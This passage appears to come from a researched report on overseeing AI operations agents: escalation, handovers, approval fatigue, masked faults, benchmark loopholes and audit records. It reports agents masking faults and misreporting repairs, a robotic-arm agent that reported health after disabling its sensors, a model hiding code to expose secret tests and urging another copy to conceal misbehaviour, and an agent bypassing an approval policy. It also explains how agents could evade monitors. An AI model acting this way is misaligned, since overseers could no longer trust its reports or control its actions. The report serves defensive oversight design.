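The paper also does not specify whether the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, including those passed to people, or only of the repairs the system carried out. If it is a share of all decisions, then 0.112 / 0.635, or about 17.6%, of the repairs went wrong, which is barely better than the runbook's 18.3%. If it is a share of repairs only, the figure is 11.2%, a substantial improvement.

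The false remediation rate was 0.112, above the budget of 0.10. The researchers argue that the rate in use can exceed the budget by at most the sum of two errors, one in the system's estimates of an action's value and one from estimating a policy's results from old records. Their argument assumes that the records cover the situations the agent will meet, which they say nobody can verify in practice. They call it an argument about controlled behaviour, not a formal guarantee. With a budget of 0.05, the rate was 0.078, so an operator who needs a rate below 0.10 should set the budget lower than that and measure the result.

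The system learned from the actions of simulated operators, not real ones. The program that simulated them chose a quarter of its actions at random and otherwise favoured repairs that suited the fault. It escalated more often when the on-call load was high and confidence in the diagnosis was low.

This simulation may have trained the gate to escalate too rarely when people are busy. The gate learned from the simulated operators' repairs, labelled by whether they failed. Under high load, the operators passed on more of the doubtful cases, so the repairs they made would tend to be safer. A gate trained on that history could predict that repairs are safer when people are busy. In the tests, it escalated 27.8% of cases at a load of 0.5 but only 2.8% at 0.8. The fixed threshold's rate also fell, from 37.1% to 7.2%.

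The researchers intended the agent to escalate less when engineers are busy, to spare them work. But engineers are busiest during a large outage, when a mistaken repair can do the most damage. Google's gateway does the reverse and asks for human approval when production looks abnormal. This seems safer for any action that could spread the outage.

### What happens while the agent waits

After it escalates, the agent should stop making changes to the service. If it was partway through a change, it should finish or undo it, whichever is the safer way to reach a state the engineer will recognise. It should also save any logs that a later restart would erase. It can keep reading metrics and updating its report.

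Other agents have to stop as well. At LegalZoom, restarts and repeated triggers each started a new investigation of the same incident, without information from the earlier ones. This produced several conflicting explanations and duplicate code changes. Requiring every agent to check a shared record of open incidents before starting work would prevent this.

The engineer may not answer the agent's request. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Silence should never count as approval, because the agent would then gain authority when nobody was watching.

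Doing nothing is often the safe default, but not if a disk is about to fill up or most users are already locked out. The owner can decide in advance what the agent may do in such a case. The mandate for prod-api, the web service used as an example earlier, might add:

> If the engineer on call does not answer within five minutes, the agent must call the second engineer. If nobody has answered after 20 minutes and more than half of users' requests are failing, the agent may send traffic to the standby copy once. It must make no other change.

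The numbers are invented. The permitted action should be easy to reverse, and the owner should have tested it, because the agent will use it when nobody is available to correct a mistake.

### What a useful handover contains

An engineer who has just woken up needs to know what decision to make, what evidence bears on it, what the agent has already changed, and which explanations it has ruled out. For prod-api, a handover might read:

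> Someone needs to decide whether to roll back release 212 or keep it and add memory. Since 03:47, 12% of requests have failed. The agent restarted the service at 03:52, and failures stopped for four minutes. The database and the network are healthy (queries linked). Release 212 went live at 02:30, and memory use has climbed since. The agent has not checked whether the release changed the database, which could make a rollback unsafe. The agent has stopped making changes.

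When Google's AI Operator hands a problem to an engineer, it posts a summary of its entire investigation to the company's incident platform so that the engineer does not have to start again. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the engineer can also follow the agent's reasoning during the investigation, comment on each step and redirect the agent. The full history is useful for checking the agent's work but could take a long time to read during an outage.

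The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, puts more emphasis on the decision left to the engineer. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the team's triage agent had posted a brief stating that customers were affected and that the cause was either a production bug or a shortage of capacity. The brief also listed the explanations the agent had excluded and recommended a next step. The engineer only had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating to the upstream team.

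Every claim in the brief linked to the query it came from. The agent works through read-only cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. For difficult judgements, it uses models from three companies and gathers more evidence when their answers differ. The agents share an escalation tracker, so ten of them investigating the same incident file a single ticket.

Somarouthu describes an earlier case in which links to the evidence are especially useful. An alarm looked like a capacity problem across a whole model, but the agent matched each error to the server group that had handled the request and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors. An engineer can check a figure like that quickly. Both cases are successes chosen by a team writing about its own product, and Somarouthu doesn't report how often the briefs were wrong.

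A wrong brief could do more harm than none. Palcuie warns that a new colleague would immediately accept Claude's explanation when it mistakes a lost cache for a capacity problem. When Claude drafts reports on past incidents, his team has it insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and the report becomes official only after someone has resolved every to-do. The "not checked" line in the sample handover also marks uncertainty, but only where the agent notices its own doubt, so the engineer should still open the evidence for the leading explanation.

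### Approval fatigue

If an agent escalates too often, engineers may start approving its proposals without reading them. In slides for SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, Budichenko asserts that this already happens and that human review therefore doesn't work. But the same slides attribute 97% of AI-related breaches to missing human oversight, which seems to conflict with that conclusion.

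Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google argue that reading every line in code review will lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping once AI produces four to ten times as much code, but they offer no data. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it, according to TechTarget. This suggests that distrust alone doesn't make people check. The survey did not measure fatigue or behaviour during an outage, when the pressure to approve quickly may be greater.

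The number of requests is easier to estimate. If an agent makes 40 decisions in a night and escalates 36.5% of them, as in the Train Ticket experiment, people receive about 15 requests. Tane's plan to monitor many more signals could make this worse. An agent that examined 2,000 weak signals a day and escalated 1% of them would still page people 20 times a day. He is right that reading an extra alert takes an agent very little work, but each page takes as much of an engineer's time as before.

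AWS recommends rejecting policy violations automatically so that only ambiguous cases reach people. It also recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue. LegalZoom has a person decide on every change to production data and accepts the delay. It found that requiring two people was hard on a small on-call team, and it treats that rule as adjustable. Microsoft's rule that a person approves every production change is simpler to enforce, but it means that even the most routine restart needs a request.

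Operators could measure approval fatigue by occasionally submitting plainly wrong proposals, with execution blocked, and counting how often reviewers approve them. If reviewers approve them more often as the number of requests per shift rises, the agent is escalating more than people can handle.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognise a bad proposal, and Palcuie worries that they will lose it. If Claude finds the fault and suggests the rollback, the engineer who approves it may learn nothing. Junior engineers would miss the easy incidents they now train on and face the hard ones unprepared. Senior engineers would lose practice, and the incentive to remove a recurring fault, because it would no longer wake them up. Palcuie presents this as an unresolved concern, but Budichenko's slides state that such losses have already occurred.

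Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills cannot scale. They think engineers should instead design the agents' limits, prepare verified examples for testing the agents, and oversee their behavior.

This is convincing for routine work, such as typing the commands to drain a location, but less so for diagnosis, because AI Operator hands over the incidents whose cause it cannot find. The engineers who receive them need to be better at diagnosis than the agent, but they will have had less practice than their predecessors. Designing good limits also requires some knowledge of how services fail.

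Teams could keep that practice by extending the first trial that Tane recommends. He tells them to have an agent investigate their noisiest alert for two weeks and to count how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. After the trial, teams could continue this on a sample of incidents, as long as the engineers write down their own diagnosis before they read the agent's.

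## How can one tell a repaired fault from a hidden one?

An agent masks a fault when it makes the alerts or metrics look healthy but leaves the fault unrepaired. Most triggers for calling a person depend on a visible problem, such as a failed repair or a rise in the errors users see. Masking sets off none of these triggers, so no engineer checks the agent's diagnosis.

### Symptom, measurement and report

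An agent can mask a fault by altering the symptom, the measurement or its own report.

Altering the symptom means changing the running system so that the fault temporarily does no harm. For example, an agent can repeatedly restart a program that leaks memory, or add servers when a program has become slow. Users benefit and the metrics are accurate, but the service now depends on the agent continuing to intervene or on someone paying for the extra servers. A graph of failed requests doesn't show either dependency.

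Changing how a fault is measured does not help users. The agent might silence an alert, raise its threshold or drop some failed requests from the count. Suppose prod-api, the example web service, receives 10,000 requests in an hour and 300 of them time out, giving a success rate of 97%. If the agent relabels the timeouts as "cancelled by user" and excludes them, the rate becomes 9,700 out of 9,700, or 100%, although 300 requests still went unanswered. A reviewer might find the change reasonable, because some users do cancel requests.

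The agent can also leave the system and the metrics unchanged and falsely claim that the repair worked. This is usually the easiest case to catch, provided somebody checks the metrics as well as the agent's summary.

Altering a symptom and making a false report can overlap. An agent does both if it restarts a leaking service, sees the alert clear and reports the fault as repaired. The report is false even though the agent's observations were accurate, because the leak remains.

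### A memory leak behind perfect availability

Suppose a service has 2,000 MB of spare memory and a bug that leaks 200 MB an hour, so the program takes memory and never releases it. Without a restart, the service would run out of memory after 10 hours and crash. An agent restarts it every 8 hours. Each restart frees the leaked memory and is quick enough that no request fails. The leak never exceeds 1,600 MB, and availability stays at 100%.

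Then traffic doubles. The bug leaks memory on every request, so the leak doubles too, to 400 MB an hour. After its next restart, the service crashes in 2,000 / 400 = 5 hours, three hours before the agent is due to restart it again.

The restarts prevent a crash only while the memory leaked between them is less than the spare memory. With 2,000 MB spare and restarts every 8 hours, the leak rate must stay below 2,000 / 8 = 250 MB an hour, which is 25% above the original rate. A rise in traffic of slightly more than 25%, well short of doubling, would therefore have caused a crash. The agent could restart the service every 4 hours instead, which would bring availability back to 100% and restore the 25% margin but leave the bug in place.

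Several ordinary measurements would have revealed the fault on the first day.

| Measurement | Value before traffic doubled | What an engineer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 100% | Nothing about the leak |
| Alert when the leak reaches 1,800 MB | Never fires, because the restart comes at 1,600 MB | Nothing about the leak |
| Restarts per day | 3 | The service depends on the agent |
| Memory growth between restarts | 200 MB an hour | Something is leaking |
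| Least spare memory before a restart | 400 MB | The margin is small |
| Memory growth per 1,000 requests, at 100,000 requests an hour | 2 MB | The leak will grow with traffic |

Memory growth would still have given a useful warning after traffic doubled. An hour after the restart, the service has lost 400 MB and has 1,600 MB left. At that rate it will crash in four hours, which is enough time to call an engineer.

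### Temporary mitigation and declared faults

Restarting a leaking service can be the right decision, for example while an engineer looks for the bug. What separates legitimate mitigation from masking is whether the agent declares the remaining fault and somebody follows it up. For the leaking service, a declaration might read:

> This service still leaks 200 MB of memory an hour, and the cause is unknown. The agent restarts it every 8 hours to prevent a crash. The restarts will no longer prevent a crash if the leak exceeds 250 MB an hour. The service's owner is responsible for the repair, which is due on Friday. The agent must call the engineer on call if the leak passes 225 MB an hour or if the repair is late.

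The declaration gives the condition under which the mitigation will fail, so monitoring software can watch for that condition. It also names a person and a deadline. If nobody responds by the deadline, the fault is hidden again in practice, even if the declaration was honest.

Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, discuss a more dangerous form of undeclared mitigation. An agent that manages a network may keep a service running by switching to a fallback mode that quietly relaxes a security policy, so the service looks healthy but is no longer safe. Under their proposal, a fallback could reduce what the service does or how much of it runs automatically, but could never silently weaken its safeguards. The agent would have to record what triggered the fallback, which restrictions apply and how normal operation resumes.

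Erman and colleagues also treat a missing record as a problem in itself, because without one nobody can justify or safely reverse what the agent did. Their article presents a design and a validation plan but no test results, and it does not cover deliberately fabricated evidence. An operator who adopts the idea should therefore have the platform record restarts and mode changes, so that the record does not depend on the agent's honesty.

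### Masking without intent

An agent can mask a fault without trying to deceive anyone. Google's AI Operator, for example, finishes its work if the alert has cleared after a waiting period. If that period were shorter than 8 hours, a restart that only stopped a leak from triggering the alert for 8 hours would satisfy such a rule.

In *Octopus Protocol*, Simeon, Wei and Fan (2026) use an AI agent to connect hardware to a computer, write the control software and keep it working. They left the system in charge of a robotic arm for 11 hours and 17 minutes, with a check every five minutes.

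The elbow motor was running hot, and the agent at first responded sensibly by limiting the motor's force. Over 2 hours and 36 minutes it then intervened 19 times, tightening its restrictions and never relaxing them. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to sheared gears, tiny fractures and a risk of fire. The agent had almost no evidence for this larger diagnosis, because the motors could report only position, load, voltage and temperature, and the camera pointed at the arm did not support it either. The agent finally shut down three joints and locked the arm. For the last 1 hour and 27 minutes it reported the system as healthy, because it had disabled every joint that could have reported a fault.

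Simeon and colleagues blame the agent's memory, a written summary that it updated and reread at each check. Nothing ever removed an old conclusion, so each diagnosis built on the previous one. They propose four changes, none of which they have implemented:

- Current readings take priority over the summary.
- Every claim cites a reading.
- Claims expire unless new evidence supports them.
- A person confirms any irreversible decision.

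This was a single run on a robotic arm, so it doesn't show how often an agent running a web service would do the same. It does show how a series of cautious decisions can end in a false report of health. A web service's operator could get a similar report if an agent shut down a failing component along with the only software that measured it.

An operator can detect a remaining fault without knowing whether the agent meant to hide it, but the right response depends on intent. If a bad stopping rule caused the masking, the operator can change the rule. If the agent knew that the fault remained and concealed it, the operator should withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, because the agent may evade the next rule too.

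### The restart loophole in ITBench

Benchmarks can reward hiding a fault if they score a repair by whether the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generic loop that restarts pods can "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. The claim comes from the STRATUS paper, which used ITBench as one of its two benchmarks.

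That paper confirms the number but describes the loophole a little differently. ITBench creates each fault with a program called a fault injector. Chen and colleagues explain that in those eight problems the injector could not recognise a pod after a restart, so within the test cluster the restart ended the fault as well as clearing the alert. An appendix adds that success in ITBench depends mainly on whether there are immediate alerts, so a restart that only hid a lasting defect might also have passed.

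Chen and colleagues found the loophole by examining what STRATUS had done, and did not test a script that only restarts pods. Such a script would probably pass the same eight problems, but this is an inference from the behaviour of an agent that also made other changes on these problems, such as switching a container to a software image whose name the model had invented. The SREGym paper is not independent confirmation, since Chen, Clark and Su co-wrote both papers.

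If the nine problems that STRATUS solved include all eight with the loophole, as the paper implies, only one of its successes involved a fault that a restart would not remove. That would be weak evidence that STRATUS can repair persistent faults. The results on the other benchmark, AIOpsLab, do not have this weakness, because Chen and colleagues inspected the successful runs and found that STRATUS had dealt with the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure.

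### How SREGym checks a repair

SREGym, a benchmark of 90 problems in live test clusters, is designed to prevent this kind of false success. Many older tests inject a symptom, for example by repeatedly killing a pod or slowing its processor, so the only real remedy is to stop the injector. SREGym instead injects defects, such as a wrong network port in a service's configuration, which stays wrong after a restart.

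In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injector runs in pods that an agent can find and switch off. SREGym puts its injector behind a proxy that the agent cannot see. When the agent declares that it has finished, SREGym checks the live system rather than the alerts. It tests whether the injected fault is gone, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the application's processes and the cluster are healthy. Some overloads can return after an apparent recovery, so SREGym keeps checking for a while in those cases.

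Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, with and without "noise" (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault). Stratus in the table is the same research system, run with newer models. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agent and model | Mitigated, no noise | Mitigated, with noise | Correct diagnosis and mitigation, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
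| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% |

Mitigation success ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, and the same agent software produced both extremes with different models. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83.3% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but 59.0% of 13 new, harder kinds of failure. Adding noise reduced the second figure to 30.8%.

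The last column shows that agents often end a fault without having diagnosed it correctly. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the gap between 78.5% and 54.8% means that about 30% of its successful mitigations lacked a correct diagnosis. Some of these agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. Others worked out the cause only after their first repairs had failed, but the diagnosis score counts only the answer they gave before starting. SREGym confirms that the injected fault is gone, so these repairs did not just mask it. On a real system, where nobody knows the true fault in advance, a repair based on a wrong diagnosis is worth checking again.

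In one of its hardware problems, SREGym made a machine's disk reads fail intermittently. In every run, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk. If an agent changed the application to retry failed reads, users might stop seeing errors while the disk continued to deteriorate.

SREGym does not measure how often agents mask faults. A failed run can mean that the agent claimed success too early or ran out of time, and the headline scores combine the two. An operator measuring masking would need to count the false claims of success separately.

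### How METR's treatment of cheating changed a score

The choice of how to count false successes also affected a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model than the one in SREGym. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

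METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same control software.

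| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

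The result is limited evidence about operations work and gives no estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would silence an alert or hide a leak. The tasks were software problems, and METR did not ask the model to keep a service running. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The post drew on confidential information, so OpenAI had to approve it before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

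Operators face the same counting problem. Suppose an agent handles 100 incidents, repairs 60, masks 25 and fails visibly on 15. Its success rate is 85% if masked faults count as successes, 80% (60 out of 75) if they are excluded, and 60% if they count as failures. An operator who has not looked for masking will report 85% without knowing that the rate depends on how masked faults are counted.

Published results from production rarely help to tell a repaired fault from a hidden one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* notes that every production report it reviewed came from the operator that built the agent, and nobody had independently replicated the results. One of these agents, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, cutting the time to find the root cause by 25.8% with 94.6% accuracy. These figures are about diagnosis, so they do not show how many repairs lasted.

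METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if a future model shows less of this, it may be behaving better or it may have learned to avoid detection. The same two explanations are possible when an operator detects less masking, so the operator should use several detection methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

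### Which methods detect which kind of masking

| Method | Altered symptom | Altered measurement | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery check the agent cannot edit | If the check lasts long enough | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements from the user's side | Only after the mitigation fails | Yes | If users are still affected |
| Recurrence rate | If the fault raises a new alert | No | If the fault raises a new alert |
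| Interventions per day | Usually | No | No |
| Alert rules under separate control | No | Yes | If the fault still triggers an alert |
| Trial without the agent's interventions | Yes, if the fault returns during the trial | No | If the agent claims a lasting repair |

No single method is enough. The leaking service would have passed any check based on users' requests until the day it crashed, and counting restarts would not have revealed the 300 missing timeouts.

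### Recovery checks

A recovery check tests whether the fault is gone and the service works, without relying on the agent's own report. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends setting an explicit criterion that the service must meet after the agent acts, since a command can finish without restoring the service. It also recommends recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the execution and the verified recovery as separate results, so that an operator can see which agents often execute changes that fail to restore the service.

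The agent must not be able to alter the check that shows whether its repair worked. *RELAY* (2026) describes a system that repairs the build files of old programs so the programs compile again. Its agent can edit those files, but it cannot change the program's source code, the input known to crash it or the settings of the tool that detects the crash. RELAY counts a recovery only after a new run confirms it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults arrive during a continuous run, likewise tracks the symptom and users' experience separately from the agent's repairs.

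A fixed check can miss problems its author did not anticipate. Simeon and colleagues point out that a camera tool that returned only black images could pass every format test. In one of their runs, an installation passed all the automatic checks even though every camera tool was broken. The agent noticed the error in a log and repaired it within a minute. Letting the agent look for further problems is therefore useful, as long as it cannot overrule a failed check.

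STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the system's components are healthy, because each check alone gives only a partial view. The leaking service would pass all three straight after a restart, and ten minutes later it would have lost only about 33 MB. A check that waited for the failure would have to run for more than 10 hours without another restart, and few operators would keep every incident open that long. It would be better to mark the incident as "mitigated" when the service recovers and as "repaired" only after it has run without help for longer than the fault previously took to return.

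### Measurements from the user's side

An agent that can change a service may also be able to change the metrics the service produces. It has less influence over requests sent from outside or failures recorded on users' devices. An operator can send test requests that follow a customer's steps, such as logging in and placing an order, every minute. These tests cover only the steps somebody thought to include, and a few requests a minute can easily miss a fault that affects one customer in a thousand.

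Google also looks for outages in what users write. Its Detectr platform collects reports from social media, customer support and product forums. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Detectr removes irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories.
2. It groups related reports that may describe the same outage.
3. It discards groups that look like noise.
4. It writes a structured report for engineers to assess.

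Google uses Detectr as a backstop for problems its metrics miss. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search have adopted it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They don't report how many false alarms it raised or how many outages it missed, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable it is.

User complaints can help reveal a fault when measurements have been altered, because an operations agent doesn't control what users report. If 300 people cannot place an order, some of them may complain even when the success rate reads 100%. But Detectr works only after users have been affected, and only if enough of them complain to form a group. A small company may receive only two complaints about a serious fault, and nobody complains about a leak that the agent's restarts keep under control.

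### Recurrence and interventions

The recurrence rate is the share of repaired faults that return within a set period, such as 30 days. An agent that repairs causes should have a lower rate than one that only clears alerts. Measuring the rate requires recognising a fault when it returns, which is difficult if every alert gets a new number or the same bug produces different symptoms. A good repair can also appear to have failed if an unrelated fault looks like the original.

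A more serious weakness is that the recurrence rate can be zero while the fault remains. The agent restarts the leaking service before its memory use reaches the alert threshold, so the alert never recurs.

Counting interventions per day reveals the hidden fault, because the service needs three restarts a day and a healthy one would need none. The trend also helps, because when the agent starts restarting the service every 4 hours, the count rises from three to six even though availability returns to 100%. Some interventions are routine, such as adding servers every morning, so an operator should compare each service's count with its own past counts.

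An agent can keep the count low by making one large change. If it adds 20,000 MB of memory to the leaking service, the next crash is 110 hours away and the agent has intervened only once. It could also schedule a script to do the restarts, which would then no longer appear as its own actions. The platform should therefore count every restart and every increase in capacity, whoever or whatever requested it.

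### Alert rules under separate control

An agent without write access to the alert rules cannot silence an alert or raise its threshold. It should also be unable to change the code that decides which requests count as failures. If the agent considers a rule wrong, it can propose a change for a person to approve or reject.

Keeping the raw request records also helps. If someone approves relabelling timeouts at prod-api, an engineer can later recalculate the success rate under the old definition and get 97% again. A reviewer may still approve a series of plausible changes that together move thresholds a long way over several months.

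Even when the rules are protected, an agent that may restart or disable components can cut off the data those rules depend on by stopping whichever one sends the measurements. The robotic arm's agent did something similar when it shut down the joints that could report faults. The monitoring software should therefore treat missing data as a fault. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* applies the same idea to the agent, which should not count as healthy if it is running but can no longer collect evidence.

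### Withholding the agent's interventions

The most direct way to find out whether a service still needs the agent's help is to withhold that help. Many services run as several identical copies, called replicas, so an operator can block the agent from intervening on one replica for a limited time and compare it with the others. This suggestion follows the logic of a controlled experiment and is not an established practice for operations agents.

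Suppose the leaking service has ten such replicas, and the agent restarts each of them every 8 hours. The operator blocks restarts of one replica and sets the trial to end after 9 hours, or sooner if the leak reaches 1,800 MB. Software outside the agent enforces both limits and restarts the replica when the trial ends. If the bug is still there, memory use will pass 1,600 MB, the level at which the agent would normally have restarted the replica, and the trial will end at 1,800 MB with an hour to spare. If a new release has fixed the bug, memory use will stay flat and the operator can stop the restarts on all ten replicas.

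In this example, measuring memory growth between restarts would have been an easier way to tell whether the fault was repaired or hidden. A trial is more useful when a fault builds up without a visible trend, such as when connections stop working after several hours. Software should enforce the block on restarts, since one unnoticed restart would spoil the result.

The main weakness is that a short trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs at random on each replica, on average once every 10 days, a one-day trial of one replica has about a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30 days. Testing ten replicas for three days would give the same chance but expose more users.

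A trial on one replica can also give the wrong result when the replicas affect one another. If the agent's other interventions keep a shared database healthy, the untouched replica benefits too and appears not to need help. Databases are poor candidates for a trial, because a copy that fails may lose or corrupt data that a restart can't restore.

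## How can thousands of small decisions be audited?

A reviewer can approve every change an agent proposes and still end up with an alert that no longer works. Suppose prod-api, the example web service, has an alert that fires when more than 2% of requests fail in an hour. The agent may propose raising or lowering the threshold by up to 10% of its current value, and an engineer accepts or rejects each proposal. Over several months, the agent proposes ten increases of 5%, each after a night with many alerts, and the engineer accepts them all.

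| Increase | Threshold | Change from the previous value | Change from the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 2.21% | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 2.55% | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 3.26% | 5% | 63% |

Ten increases of 5%, none of them near the limit, compound to about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). At 10,000 requests an hour, the alert threshold has risen from 200 failures to about 326.

Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. Approving every step would end its autonomy, but approving only the plan would leave everything afterwards unchecked, so Microsoft checks each effect on production as it happens. This works well for stopping a single dangerous action, but a check that looks at one change at a time would probably have passed all ten increases.

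### Fixed baselines and change budgets

The simplest remedy is to measure each change from a fixed baseline, a value that a person chose on a known date for a known reason. If the same 10% limit were measured from the original 2%, software would reject the second increase because it would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

Baselines sometimes have to change, for instance after a service redesign. But if the owner resets the baseline to the current value every quarter, the agent can raise the threshold by 10% each time, or 46% a year. The owner should therefore keep the original value on file and check how far the threshold has moved from it before agreeing to a new baseline.

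A baseline also misses changes that cancel out. If an agent raises a threshold every evening and lowers it every morning, a comparison with the baseline at noon shows no change. A budget for total change would catch this, because it adds up the size of every change, whether up or down. With a budget of 20% in any 30 days, the agent could make four changes of 5% and would then need a person's permission for a fifth. The operator still needs the baseline to limit how far a setting moves over time, because the budget only limits how fast it moves.

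Several settings can also drift together. For example, an alert might fire when 2% of requests have failed for five minutes. At 1,000 requests a minute, 100 requests fail before it fires. If the agent raises both numbers by 20%, the alert fires only after 2.4% of requests have failed for six minutes. That is 144 failures, or 44% more. It would be better to set the budget on the effect that matters, which here is the number of failures before someone is called. An operator can also replay past outages against the current alert rules and count how many would still trigger a call.

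Bilal and colleagues propose something similar for agents that repair systems without approval. Their "operational assurance contract" includes a scheduled audit of repeated actions and limits on long-run drift and on how often the agent acts. The contract is still untested as a whole.

### What an audit record should contain

An operator needs a record of changes to add them up. Microsoft wants a platform to trace every consequential effect back to the person who requested it, the authority behind it and the evidence for it, and to show what the agent did and which systems and data were involved. That list covers the decision but not what happened next. A fuller record of the 3:47 a.m. restart of prod-api might look like this, with some details invented.

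| Field | Entry | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Memory alert at 03:47 | Monitoring software |
| Evidence seen | Memory at 94%, no recent release, with each query and its output | The platform that runs the agent's tools |
| Action | One restart | The gateway that carried it out |
| Target | prod-api, production | The gateway |
| Authority | Current mandate, approved by the engineer on call at 03:51 | The permission system |
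| Result | Memory at 42%, users' requests succeeding | The recovery check |
| Later recurrence | Same alert 19 hours later | Monitoring software, added afterwards |

The evidence field should hold the raw output as well as the agent's summary of it. Bilal and colleagues define an "evidence trace" as the ordered list of every tool call and its output. An auditor can then see what information the agent had at 03:50, even if the original metrics have since expired. For documents such as runbooks, they also want a record of the source, how long the document remains valid and whether newer evidence exists, because outdated instructions can be worse than none.

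The last field can't be filled in at the time of the repair. Software has to add it when the fault returns and link it to the earlier repair. Without that link, an auditor would see two successful restarts instead of one unrepaired leak. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that engineers could also use such a record to trace a change to the operation that caused it, and as a starting point for reversing the change. This is a position paper, and its experiments did not test the proposal.

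### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each of Google's agents to leave a complete, unchangeable record tied to its own unique identity. An agent could damage an editable record by accident. For example, if asked to free space on a full disk, it might delete old log files, including the audit record.

The agent's account should therefore have no permission to write to the record or delete from it. The systems in the right-hand column of the table write the entries, and the storage accepts additions but no edits. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later fingerprint. Somebody with full control of the storage could still recompute the whole chain, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint on a separate system.

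An unaltered record can still be incomplete, because a gateway logs only the actions that pass through it. Microsoft's agent once shut down a virtual machine by a route that the approval policy did not cover. Operators can look for such routes by comparing the gateway's record with the systems' own logs. If prod-api restarted five times and the gateway recorded only four restarts, someone has to explain the unrecorded one.

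### Stated reasons and recorded actions

Google also has its agents log their reasoning, including the signals they used, the explanations they considered, why they chose an action and how confident they were. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that showing this reasoning to engineers and keeping traces of what the agents executed makes every decision fully auditable.

An entry made by the gateway establishes that a restart happened. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence of why it happened, as in the PocketOS case, because the model may leave out what led to the action.

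Stated reasons still help auditors decide what to check. If the agent writes that it restarted prod-api because the database was healthy, an auditor can look for the database query in the trace. Without that query, the reason is unsupported. Finding it shows that the agent had the information, but not that it based the restart on it. When Microsoft's agent shut down the virtual machine, a trace would have shown that safety checks were missing, whatever reason the agent gave.

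### How many actions must people check?

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes in a month, and experts review a random sample of 100 and find no errors. If a fraction p of all the changes are bad, the probability that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, which still allows up to about 60 bad changes among the 2,000.

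Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer. A clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 1%, or 20 bad actions. The calculation assumes reviewers recognise every bad action. If they recognise only 80% of them, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate as high as 3.7%, or about 74 bad actions.

A company might tolerate 60 needless restarts but would not accept 60 mistaken database failovers. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are high-risk. A random sample of 100 contains one of these on average, and about 36% of such samples contain none. Experts who find no mistakes in the sample therefore learn almost nothing about the actions that could do the most damage. They should review all 20 and draw their sample of 100 from the other 1,980, which raises the number of reviews from 100 to 120.

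The agent should not decide which actions count as high-risk. Software can sort them by operation and target instead. A dangerous action labeled low-risk would have only a one-in-20 chance of review, so reviewers can also check the label on each action in the random sample. The software should draw that sample after the month ends, so that the agent cannot find out beforehand which actions people will read.

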